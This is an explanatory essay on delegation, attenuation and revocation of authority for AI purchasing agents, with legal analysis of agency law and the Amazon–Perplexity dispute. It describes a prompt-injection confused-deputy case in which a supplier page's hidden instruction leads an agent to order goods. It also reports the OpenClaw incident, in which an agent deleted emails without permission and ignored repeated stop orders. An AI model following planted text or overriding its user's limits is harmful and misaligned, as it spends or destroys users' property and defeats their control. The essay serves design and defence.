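Engineers usually permit delegation but require attenuation, which means that a sub-agent's authority may be no wider than that of its parent, the agent that appointed it. Let *S*₀ be the scope of the firm's grant to the toner agent, *S*₁ the scope that the toner agent writes for a sub-agent, and so on down the chain. After *n* onward grants, the last agent's authority is

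*A*ₙ = *S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ.

The symbol ∩ means intersection, or what all the grants have in common. Each further grant can remove from the result but can't add to it, so *A*ₙ always lies within *A*ₙ₋₁.

For instance, the firm lets the toner agent buy toner from Suppliers A and B, up to $500 a month, until 31 December. The toner agent tells a sub-agent to buy toner and paper from Suppliers B and C, up to $200 an order, until 31 January. The sub-agent may then buy only toner, only from Supplier B, within both spending limits, and only until 31 December. The instruction to buy paper or use Supplier C has no effect, because the toner agent couldn't pass on authority it didn't have.

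South describes two ways software can apply this rule. The toner agent can ask a central authorisation server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets whoever holds a token make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. In either case, the supplier must be able to verify the whole chain back to the firm, not just the identity of the last sub-agent.

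Attenuation requires software to tell which of two scopes is narrower. This is easy for dates, amounts and lists of suppliers. It is harder to tell whether "compatible cartridges" falls within "printer toner", or whether "keep the office printing" is wider than "buy toner". Attenuation also doesn't determine whether the agent may delegate at all, so an agent that hands a stranger a tiny part of its authority may break the common-law rule even though it has attenuated correctly.

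### Six types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a way to record both whether an agent may delegate and on what terms. They work at Huawei, and they object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while an agent's circumstances and helpers keep changing. They would instead keep every delegation in a graph, a network of recorded relations such as "Alice delegates to the planning agent", and consult it at each request. They distinguish six types of delegation:

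| Type | What it allows | Toner example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The agent may use the whole purchasing account |
| Scoped | Only some of the delegator's acts or resources | The agent may buy toner but not furniture |
| Conditional | Acts only while a stated condition holds | The agent may order only from the firm's own network |
| Depth-bounded | Onward delegation for at most *K* steps | With *K* = 0 the agent may appoint nobody; with *K* = 1 it may appoint sub-agents, but they may appoint nobody |
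| Time-limited | Acts only within a stated period | The authority ends on 31 December |
| Group approval | Acts only if enough people have approved the delegation | Two of three managers must agree |

Most of these types are restrictions that a principal can combine, and the agent must then satisfy all of them. A time limit is a special kind of condition. Adding a condition to a full delegation makes it conditional, since the agent can no longer use the delegator's authority without limit. The toner grant is scoped and time-limited, and adding *K* = 0 would make the common-law default explicit.

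In the basic design, an agent may open a folder only if it meets two conditions. A chain of valid delegations must connect it to a human who may open that folder, and it must have an active session, or period of work, in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that software following their rules gives an agent access only when both conditions hold, and that adding agents doesn't change human users' permissions. The proof doesn't show that authority narrows at every step. Ibrahim and Li leave the ranking of wider and narrower scopes to whoever writes the rules for a particular field, and a formal treatment to later work. They only sketch how to implement depth limits and group approval.

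They also measured speed, using artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest Drive test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took about 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agents, but the mean time more than doubled because some checks were much slower. These delays would hardly matter to a purchasing agent. No actual AI agents took part in the tests, so the results are not evidence of how agents would use the power to delegate.

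### When every limit holds and the budget doesn't

Attenuation can fail even if every sub-agent obeys it. Suppose the toner agent copies its own $500 monthly limit into the grants of its three sub-agents. No sub-agent's limit is higher than the parent's, so all three grants are valid. In June each sub-agent buys $500 of toner, and the firm owes $1,500.

The formula compares each sub-agent's limit with the firm's limit, but the firm wanted to limit the total. If the three spend *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the software has checked that

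*x*₁ ≤ $500, *x*₂ ≤ $500 and *x*₃ ≤ $500,

while the firm needs

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ $500.

Checking each sub-agent's spending limit doesn't ensure that their combined spending stays within the budget. The graph that Ibrahim and Li describe wouldn't reveal the overspending by itself either, because it records who may act for whom and not how much they have spent. The firm would probably have to pay, since each supplier received orders with valid credentials and had no reason to suspect that other sub-agents were spending the same budget.

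One solution is to divide the budget in advance. The toner agent gives each sub-agent a share, and the total of these shares and anything it keeps for itself may not exceed $500. If a sub-agent appoints its own helpers, it divides its share in the same way. The agents don't need to contact each other before ordering, so this works even when the sub-agents run on different companies' computers.

The drawback is that money can be left with a sub-agent that doesn't need it. An equal split gives each sub-agent about $167, which isn't enough for a $180 pair of cartridges, so the office could run out of toner with the whole $500 unspent. Shares of $200, $200 and $100 would let two of the sub-agents buy the usual pair, but none could buy the $240 substitute.

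The alternative is a shared counter that every sub-agent must check before it orders, so that any of them can use whatever remains of the $500. The counter has to reserve money for each order when it arrives, as ChainIT's protocol does. If the counter fails or can't be reached, the sub-agents have to stop buying or risk going over the limit. A shared counter also doesn't prevent one sub-agent from spending the whole budget on the first of the month.

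The counter is the better choice for the toner firm because all the orders can go through the firm's purchasing server and a short interruption would do little harm. Dividing the budget makes more sense when the sub-agents don't share a server or can't wait for an answer.

South suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses, which would cap the damage a faulty agent can do. But this limit is also meant as a total across all copies of the credential. If three sub-agents each hold a copy good for two orders, they could place six unless something counts their orders together.

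### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority for a person or program that lacks that authority. Suppose a price-checking sub-agent is allowed to read suppliers' websites but not to place orders. A supplier's page contains an instruction for purchasing software to buy two more pairs of cartridges. The sub-agent includes this text in its report, and the toner agent places the order.

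The order passes every check because the sub-agent never exceeded its authority and the toner agent is allowed to buy toner. But the request came from the supplier, which has no right to decide what the firm buys. A human buyer couldn't reasonably believe, from a seller's request alone, that the firm wanted more toner, so she would have no actual authority for the purchase under the Restatement's test.

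Ibrahim and Li consider a related case. A programmer uses a planning agent, which lets one sub-agent read documents and another change the program code. A design document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code. The instruction may influence the sub-agent that reads the document, but if the software checks every request that sub-agent makes, it will block any attempt to access the code.

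This protection is valuable, but it covers only the agent that read the document. If that agent includes the instruction in a summary for the planner, and the planner passes it to the agent that is allowed to change code, the check can still succeed because the chain of delegations back to Alice is valid. Narrow grants reduce the number of agents an attacker can usefully confuse, but they don't help if the confused agent has the authority the attacker needs.

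In principle, the remedy is to check the authority of both the agent carrying out a request and whoever first made it. The toner agent would refuse an order it could trace only to a supplier's page. Ordinary software can do this if each request arrives with a record of its origin. It is harder with a language model, which reads the manager's instructions, the sub-agent's report and the supplier's text together, so nobody can easily tell which of them led to the order.

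### Can a designer predict where a right will end up?

All the checks described so far determine whether an agent may place a particular order now. Before allowing any delegation, a firm might also want to know whether the right to order could ever reach an agent that shouldn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this for every possible set of rules.

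Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command changes the table if certain rights are present, using one or more basic operations: adding or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

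A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, because any useful system lets people share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the subjects the owner trusts before checking whether a right can leak. The toner firm would leave out its manager, who could give anyone the right to order but presumably won't.

The proof shows that such commands can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape for its memory. A line of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. Each subject's rights over itself represent the symbol on its part of the tape and, at one position, the state of the machine. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The commands are written so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm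 can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether the right will leak.

This doesn't mean that every system is unsafe, or that nobody can prove a particular one safe. Harrison and colleagues identify two restrictions under which an algorithm always gives an answer:

- Each command performs only one basic operation. No command can then create a subject and also give it rights, so an algorithm needs to examine only a limited number of steps. But this rules out even a command that creates a file and makes someone its owner. It would also rule out creating a sub-agent and giving it authority in one step.
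- No command creates anything. The table then has a fixed size and a limited number of possible states, though checking them probably takes a time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof about one-operation commands. Harrison and colleagues had wrongly assumed that they could ignore deletions when looking for a leak, but their result still holds. Tripunitara and Li also argued that it is more natural to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, and showed that no algorithm can always answer that question either.

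Other restrictions are more practical. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 for which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. A designer who wants predictable delegation should therefore choose simple rules from the start, since complicated ones may be impossible to analyse. The toner firm could let its purchasing agent create at most three sub-agents and forbid them to delegate further. The firm could then list every agent that might ever hold the right to order, apart from any given that right by the people it trusts to grant authority.

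## How can authority be withdrawn from an agent that is already acting?

A firm that can list every agent with authority to place orders still needs a way to withdraw that authority, sometimes quickly. Suppose a fault makes the toner agent send an order every two seconds. The manager has to end the agent's authority, tell the suppliers and stop the orders, and she may do these at three different times.

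### Who needs notice?

Williston explains in *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, that a principal can end an agent's authority by notice even if doing so breaches a contract between them. The principal may have to pay for the breach. Apparent authority can continue after the revocation, so the firm has to tell the suppliers as well as the agent.

Requiring notice protects people who act in good faith on old information. If authority ended as soon as the manager decided to withdraw it, a human buyer who placed an order an hour later, unaware of the decision, would have breached a duty to the firm.

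Some events end an agent's authority even if the agent has no notice of them. Under section 3.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, if a sole trader dies, her agent keeps its actual authority until it has notice of the death. But if a company ceases to exist or begins closing down, its agent's actual authority ends without notice, unless some other law provides otherwise. A program that waits for a revocation message could therefore keep buying toner for a firm that is being dissolved.

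Other powers, such as a lender's power to sell pledged goods, survive revocation. Under section 3.13, a power given as security ends when the borrower repays the loan, when a sale becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. A proxy, which lets someone vote another person's shares, can also be irrevocable if it complies with the relevant statute. A credential for such a power needs a field stating who may cancel it, because if every signer could revoke, the borrower could cancel the lender's power to sell.

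For an ordinary grant, software might give the suppliers notice automatically. If the suppliers have agreed to check a token's status before each order, one that skipped the check would have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority. Without such an agreement, the firm should write to the suppliers.

### How fast does a credential stop working?

The simplest technical method is to give the agent tokens that expire quickly. A token works for ten minutes, say, and then the agent has to ask the issuer for another. To withdraw authority, the firm tells the issuer to refuse. Nobody has to contact the suppliers, but the agent can use its current token until it expires. South points out that long tasks may outlive their tokens, so engineers let agents renew them. If a firm cancels the current token but leaves renewal switched on, the agent can get a new one.

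The issuer can publish a revocation list, which contains the identifiers of cancelled credentials. Each supplier downloads the list at intervals and checks every token it receives against it. Alternatively, the supplier can ask the issuer about the token each time the agent uses it. To save time, the supplier may cache the answer and reuse it for a short period.

The number of orders that can follow a revocation is at most

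*longest delay before the supplier learns of it ÷ time between orders.*

For an agent that orders every two seconds, the results are:

| Method | Longest delay | Orders after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute token, no status check | 600 seconds | Up to 300 |
| Revocation list downloaded every five minutes | 300 seconds | Up to 150 |
| Issuer's answer cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Up to 15 |
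| Issuer asked at every order | Almost none | None, except an order already in progress |

The table's figures are worst cases. If the firm is equally likely to revoke at any moment in a ten-minute token's life, the agent will send about 150 more orders on average. The table also counts only orders sent after the issuer records the revocation, so it leaves out the 1,800 orders the agent sends if the manager takes an hour to notice the fault.

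At $180 each, 300 orders would cost $54,000, more than the firm's $40,000 credit line. But if every order goes through a purchasing server that enforces the $500 monthly limit, only two will succeed, because the third would bring the total to $540. A spending limit and a fast status check therefore protect against the same fault in different ways. The status check matters more for acts that have no running total to limit them, such as deleting files.

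The most drastic method is to disable the agent's identity. South argues that when a company retires an agent or suspects that someone has taken it over, the company should remove the agent's identity as well as cancel its current credentials, and every connected system should remove the permissions that went with that identity. Many companies already do this for departing employees through SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, and an experimental extension would cover agents. Removing the identity also ends every other task the agent was doing. The removal takes effect at a supplier only when the supplier hears about it, so the delays in the table still apply.

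### Checking authority when the agent uses it

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp), another early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, is based on four axioms. The first two are that knowing who an agent is doesn't establish that it has authority, and that a permission nobody enforces is only advisory. The third is that a system must evaluate authority when the agent acts, rather than when it logs in or receives its credential. The fourth is that authority depends on the current state of the principal, the agent, the scope and the conditions of the grant.

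If a supplier checks the toner agent's token at nine o'clock and keeps the session open all day, revoking the token at five past nine has no effect until the next morning. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use".

The third axiom is stricter than the Restatement, under which an agent keeps its authority until it learns of the revocation. A supplier's gateway that followed the axiom would refuse the agent's orders as soon as the record changed. The firm would lose little, since it wanted the orders to stop.

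Even a fresh status check shows only what has been recorded. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps acting on valid credentials after its purpose has ended. If the firm gets rid of its last printer in August, the toner agent's token will pass every status check until 31 December unless someone records that the task is over. Bucci and colleagues therefore want systems to track tasks separately from credentials, so that renewing a token overnight doesn't also renew the task. They find that no widely adopted standard specifies when a task should end.

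They also worry about principals who can't revoke anything because they are ill, unreachable or losing mental capacity. They propose that systems monitor a principal's condition and sort it into five states:

- normal;
- temporarily unavailable;
- impaired;
- unresponsive;
- permanently incapacitated.

A system would infer the person's state from signs such as whether they respond and whether their behaviour has changed. If it judged them impaired, the agent would keep to what they had approved in advance and would not treat new instructions as authoritative.

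This could protect an elderly man whose agent pays his bills if a fraudster persuades him to change the payee, but it could also prevent a healthy person who behaves unusually from stopping her own agent. Section 3.08 of the Restatement sets a much higher threshold. An individual's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court or similar body has declared it. The section also lets a person sign a document that keeps the agent's authority in force despite a loss of capacity. Bucci and colleagues accept that it is an open question who should determine a person's state. Whatever the answer, an agent should probably obey an instruction to stop even from someone it considers impaired, because stopping seldom does as much harm as making a new payment.

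### Withdrawal along a chain

If the toner agent has passed some of its authority to sub-agents, withdrawing the firm's original grant should end their authority too, because attenuation keeps it within that grant. In practice, this happens only if the supplier checks the firm's grant as well as the sub-agent's own token.

The delay can grow with the length of the chain. Suppose the toner agent has appointed a sub-agent, which has appointed a helper, and each has its own server that checks only the level above and caches the answer for 30 seconds. If the helper's supplier also caches answers for 30 seconds, a revocation could take up to 90 seconds to pass through all three caches, enough time for 45 orders. If the supplier checked the whole chain directly, with one 30-second cache, the limit would be 15 orders.

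A central server that issues every sub-agent's token can record them all and cancel them together. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits make this harder, because the issuer may never learn that a sub-agent's token exists. The practical solution is for every token derived from the original to carry the original's identifier, so that cancelling that identifier cancels them all.

In law, a subagent is also an agent of the original principal, so the firm can presumably revoke its authority directly, though it would have to give the subagent notice. It must also know that the subagent exists. Bucci and colleagues warn that short-lived subagents may shut down without leaving a record of who authorised them. They also think that forbidding delegation altogether would backfire, because agents would share credentials instead. If three subagents shared one token, the firm couldn't withdraw authority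 from a faulty one without stopping the other two.

### What happens to acts half done?

Even with a check at every order, the manager may click "revoke" while an order is on its way to Supplier A. Bucci and colleagues consider this race between order and revocation unavoidable. The firm can still settle which came first by sending both through a single queue on its purchasing server, which processes orders that arrived before the revocation and rejects those that arrived after it.

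Suppose the $180 order arrived first, and the agent is waiting for the supplier's confirmation when its authority ends. Revocation doesn't cancel a contract the agent made with authority. The firm could stop the agent immediately, which prevents further harm but may leave the manager unsure whether she has bought anything. The $180 would also stay reserved in the monthly budget until someone released it.

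The firm could instead let the agent finish safely, for example by receiving the confirmation and recording the purchase but placing no new orders. The agent would need to keep a little authority to do this, such as a second token that can only read order statuses. This makes sense when the firm has changed its plans, but it is dangerous if an attacker controls the agent.

To undo the purchase, the supplier has to accept a cancellation or return. An employee would have to request it, because an agent whose credential no longer works can't. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) suggests that a system might go back to its last consistent state. This works well inside a single database, which can save a group of changes together or discard them all, but not for a box of cartridges that has already left the warehouse.

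A designer can reduce the problem by ordering the agent's steps so that an interruption does little damage. An agent that moves the firm to a new toner supplier, for example, should sign the new contract before it cancels the old one. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the firm has two suppliers for a while instead of none.

### When the issuer can't be reached

Checking authority at every use takes time. A 50-millisecond check makes no practical difference to an agent that places an order every two seconds, but an agent that checks before reading each of 10,000 files spends more than eight minutes on the checks.

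Availability is usually the harder problem. An issuer that is reachable 99.9% of the time is unreachable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a chain depends on four such issuers that fail independently, at least one will be unreachable for a total of nearly three hours a month.

A supplier that can't check a token must either refuse or accept the order. If it accepts, an agent with a revoked token could place almost 1,300 orders during those 43 minutes. An attacker who held such a token would also have a reason to block the connection to the issuer. Bucci and colleagues would therefore make refusal the default, as some military proposals for AI agents do.

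Fernandez adds that software should respond differently when an agent lacks authority than when its authority can't be established. In his proposal, software uses current information to check an agent's authority immediately before each act. It allows the act if the agent has authority and denies it if not. If a necessary fact is missing or too uncertain, the software halts the act, looks for the missing information and tries again. In his example, the software has to assess the risk of a payment, and the uncertainty of that assessment can be at most 0.2. It allows the payment at an uncertainty of 0.1 and halts it at 0.35.

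Fernandez proves that his system never acts without establishing authority, but this follows almost directly from how he defines the system, and he reports no tests. He acknowledges that the system may stay halted indefinitely if the information never arrives. Retrying a halted action can also cause mistakes. If the toner agent's order halts in the morning and the manager buys cartridges by phone at noon, the software should check whether the office still needs toner before it lets the order through in the afternoon.

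Fernandez thinks that in safety-critical systems halting is always better than acting without established authority. Bucci and colleagues say that continuing may be right in safety-critical systems and for emergency access, provided that the designers justify the exception in advance. Their position is more convincing, since an agent that controls the ventilation in an operating theatre shouldn't turn it off because a server has stopped responding. For toner, refusal is the better default, since the office can wait 43 minutes for cartridges. A firm that found this too strict could let suppliers rely on the last confirmed status for five minutes, at the risk of 150 unwanted orders.

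Status checks also reveal information about the firm. If suppliers query the issuer about every order, the issuer learns which suppliers the firm uses and how often it buys. A revocation list is more private because the supplier downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which entry the supplier wanted. Outsiders may still learn from the list that a particular firm has withdrawn an agent's authority, unless the identifiers on it mean nothing to them.

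The issuer could also send suppliers a message whenever a token's status changes. Bucci and colleagues expect two existing standards for sharing security events between organisations, SSF and CAEP, to carry such messages. This avoids a query for every order, but the issuer has to know in advance which suppliers to tell, and a supplier that hears nothing can't be sure whether the token is still valid or the message got lost.

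### Telling the model to stop

All of these methods restrict the agent's access. A user in a hurry is more likely to type "stop", which works only if the software acts on the message or the model reads and follows it.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described a failure to withdraw authority from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting messages anyway.

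Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, which was running the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes there, after it had deleted hundreds of emails.

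The screenshot suggests that the agent planned to delete only part of Yue's inbox, since one command was meant to spare messages from after 15 February and any on a list of messages to keep. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, however, quotes a later retelling in which the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

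Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, software replaces the earlier text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened text left out her order not to act. She wasn't sure her diagnosis was complete. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one.

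Under agency law, Yue's agent never had authority to delete emails, so there was none for her to revoke. Like Emily's agent in AuthorizationBench, it had permission only to make suggestions. But it had the technical access to delete, and none of her messages removed that access. If her email service had checked the agent's credential before every deletion, she could have stopped the deletions by cancelling the credential from her phone, whether or not the agent read her messages.

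The agent later apologised and said it had saved a firm rule to get her approval before acting. Like her original instruction, that rule is text that works only if the model reads and follows it.

OpenClaw's developers have since made the agent easier to stop. The notes to test version 2026.2.24 list new phrases that abort a task, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three orders she typed. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my emails" wouldn't count. This strict matching lets a manager write "stop ordering from Supplier B" without making the toner agent abandon everything else.

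Any other message sent during a task goes to the model by default and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, arrives only after the commands already under way have finished. If one of those commands deletes emails in a loop, the request to stop could arrive after the emails have been deleted. The software may have worked differently in February, so this doesn't establish why Yue's messages failed.

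Stopping the main task may not stop everything it started. The FAQ tells users to ask the agent to end any programs it has left running in the background, but a manager who no longer trusts the toner agent would want to end them herself. She should also cancel the agent's credential, because shutting down one computer doesn't stop a sub-agent that is using a valid token on another.

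## Whose consent does an agent need, and when is that consent valid?

An agent may need consent from others besides the firm that uses it. A purchasing manager can give only her firm's consent by clicking "Allow", and cancelling the agent's credential withdraws only that consent. The supplier may never have agreed to let a program use its website, and the receptionist whose name and mobile number the agent enters in a delivery form may not have agreed to that either.

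### Three consents behind one click

Suppose the manager installs a browser assistant and clicks "Let the assistant shop for me". One purchase may then require three separate consents:

- The user's consent to the agent's act. The manager's click lets the assistant spend the firm's money, and a credential or payment mandate can record this.
- The website's consent to the agent's entry. Supplier A may welcome customers but not automated software, especially on pages that need a password.
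- Other people's consent to what the agent does with their data or property. The receptionist may not want her mobile number in a supplier's database.

The manager's consent doesn't replace the supplier's or the receptionist's, because she doesn't own the supplier's server or the receptionist's phone number. Likewise, a supplier that welcomes every shopping agent hasn't given this one permission to spend the firm's money.

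The law doesn't always require all three. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company may use someone's personal data without consent if it has another lawful ground, such as needing the data to carry out a contract with that person. If the receptionist hasn't consented, the firm needs another lawful ground, because the manager's click doesn't count as the receptionist's consent.

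### Amazon's complaint about Comet

In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, American courts have been working out how the user's consent relates to the website's. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of how the dispute began. Amazon told Perplexity that AI agents had to act transparently in its store and that Comet was not permitted there. A Perplexity executive replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", although Perplexity's own marketing said it was. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October its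 lawyers sent a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing, and that using "code rather than a lockpick" did not make this lawful, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. Amazon also said that Perplexity's Comet created security risks and spoiled the shopping experience Amazon tailors to each customer.

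Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and said that internet users should be free to choose their own AI. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes its claim that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. That may well have been one of Amazon's motives. Neither company disputed that users wanted Comet to shop for them, so the case depended on whether Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission.

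### Computer-access law before AI agents

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Victims with large enough losses can also sue. California has a similar statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

The CFAA prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but it doesn't cover every misuse of the information on them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to obtain that information, even though his purpose was improper. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act probably doesn't cover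 web pages that anyone can read without a password. A toner agent that only compares public prices therefore runs much less risk under this law than one that logs in.

The closest precedent for Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it offered its users $100 if they recruited enough friends, and with their permission it used their Facebook accounts to send invitations. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

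The court accepted that Power could at first have reasonably thought its users' permission was enough. After the letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission and knew it didn't have it. The court compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, the key doesn't entitle him to go back in.

The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. Power was liable because it continued after Facebook had specifically told it to stop.

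### Who entered Amazon's computers?

Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a barrier. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco relied on *Power Ventures* to rule in Amazon's favour. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both statutes. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

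The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organisations joined. As the judges looked for an analogy at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to describe the facts was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to remarks carried by Stockopedia. On that description, Perplexity would be in much the same position as Power Ventures.

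On 4 August 2026, the panel vacated the injunction, concluding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the decision depended heavily on Comet's design. The browser on the user's device communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

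The assistant couldn't be the one who accessed them either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. They reached the same result under California's law.

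The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had entered, so the ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission replaces the website's. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users.

A distinction based on which computer contacts Amazon is also fragile. If the same assistant ran on Perplexity's servers and logged in from there, the user's instruction and Amazon's objection would be the same, but the legal answer might be the opposite. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy published his post, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users. He writes that at some point, which nobody has yet defined, the provider itself would become the legally relevant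 actor.

### The dispute since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon went back to the district court with an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable. The "tool, not a person" argument is no defence to a claim about employees.

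In the latest ruling, from around 1 December 2026, the judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let Amazon proceed with those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). At this stage Amazon only has to describe conduct that would be unlawful if it happened, so no court has yet decided whether Perplexity did anything wrong.

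Websites can also refuse agents without suing anyone. In September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed its users a message saying that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and that Meta declined. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

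The August ruling gives the toner firm little reassurance. If the agent logs in to Supplier B's website from the firm's own computer, the firm is the one accessing the site. A supplier whose terms forbid automated purchasing could close the firm's account or sue for breach of contract. If the supplier also told the firm in writing to stop, *Power Ventures* might apply to the firm itself. The firm can avoid most of this risk by using an agent that identifies itself and leaves when a site refuses it.

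A rule that agents must always respect such refusals would protect even a supplier that bans them simply because they compare prices well. Goldman is uneasy about both enforcing such bans and disregarding them. Websites need to be able to keep out hostile software, but they tend to claim more control than they need, and people could face legal claims for ordinary browsing. Competition law seems a better remedy for an abusive ban than letting each agent decide which refusals to ignore.

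### What makes consent valid?

A website's owner can refuse entry for almost any reason, but a person's consent to the use of their data has to meet stricter conditions. Under the GDPR, which sets out these conditions in the most detail, consent must be informed, specific and freely given. The person must express it through a clear statement or action, and they may withdraw it at any time.

*Informed* means the person knows who will use the data and for what. A Comet user who asks for help with shopping may not realise that the assistant sends screenshots of her account to Perplexity. The screenshots could also contain the addresses of friends she has sent presents to, and those friends know nothing about it.

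Consent is *specific* when a person has agreed to a particular purpose. If the toner firm lets a provider process its invoices to place orders, an employee named on those invoices hasn't thereby agreed to let the provider train a new model on them. In agency law, blanket consent to an agent's disloyal conduct is invalid for a similar reason.

Consent is *freely given* if the person could have refused without suffering for it. A receptionist may feel that she can't refuse when her employer asks to share her mobile number with a supplier, and European regulators are wary of employees' consent to their employers for this reason. The firm would do better to give the supplier the front desk's number. A website can also undermine free choice by refusing to sell toner unless the buyer accepts tracking that the sale doesn't require.

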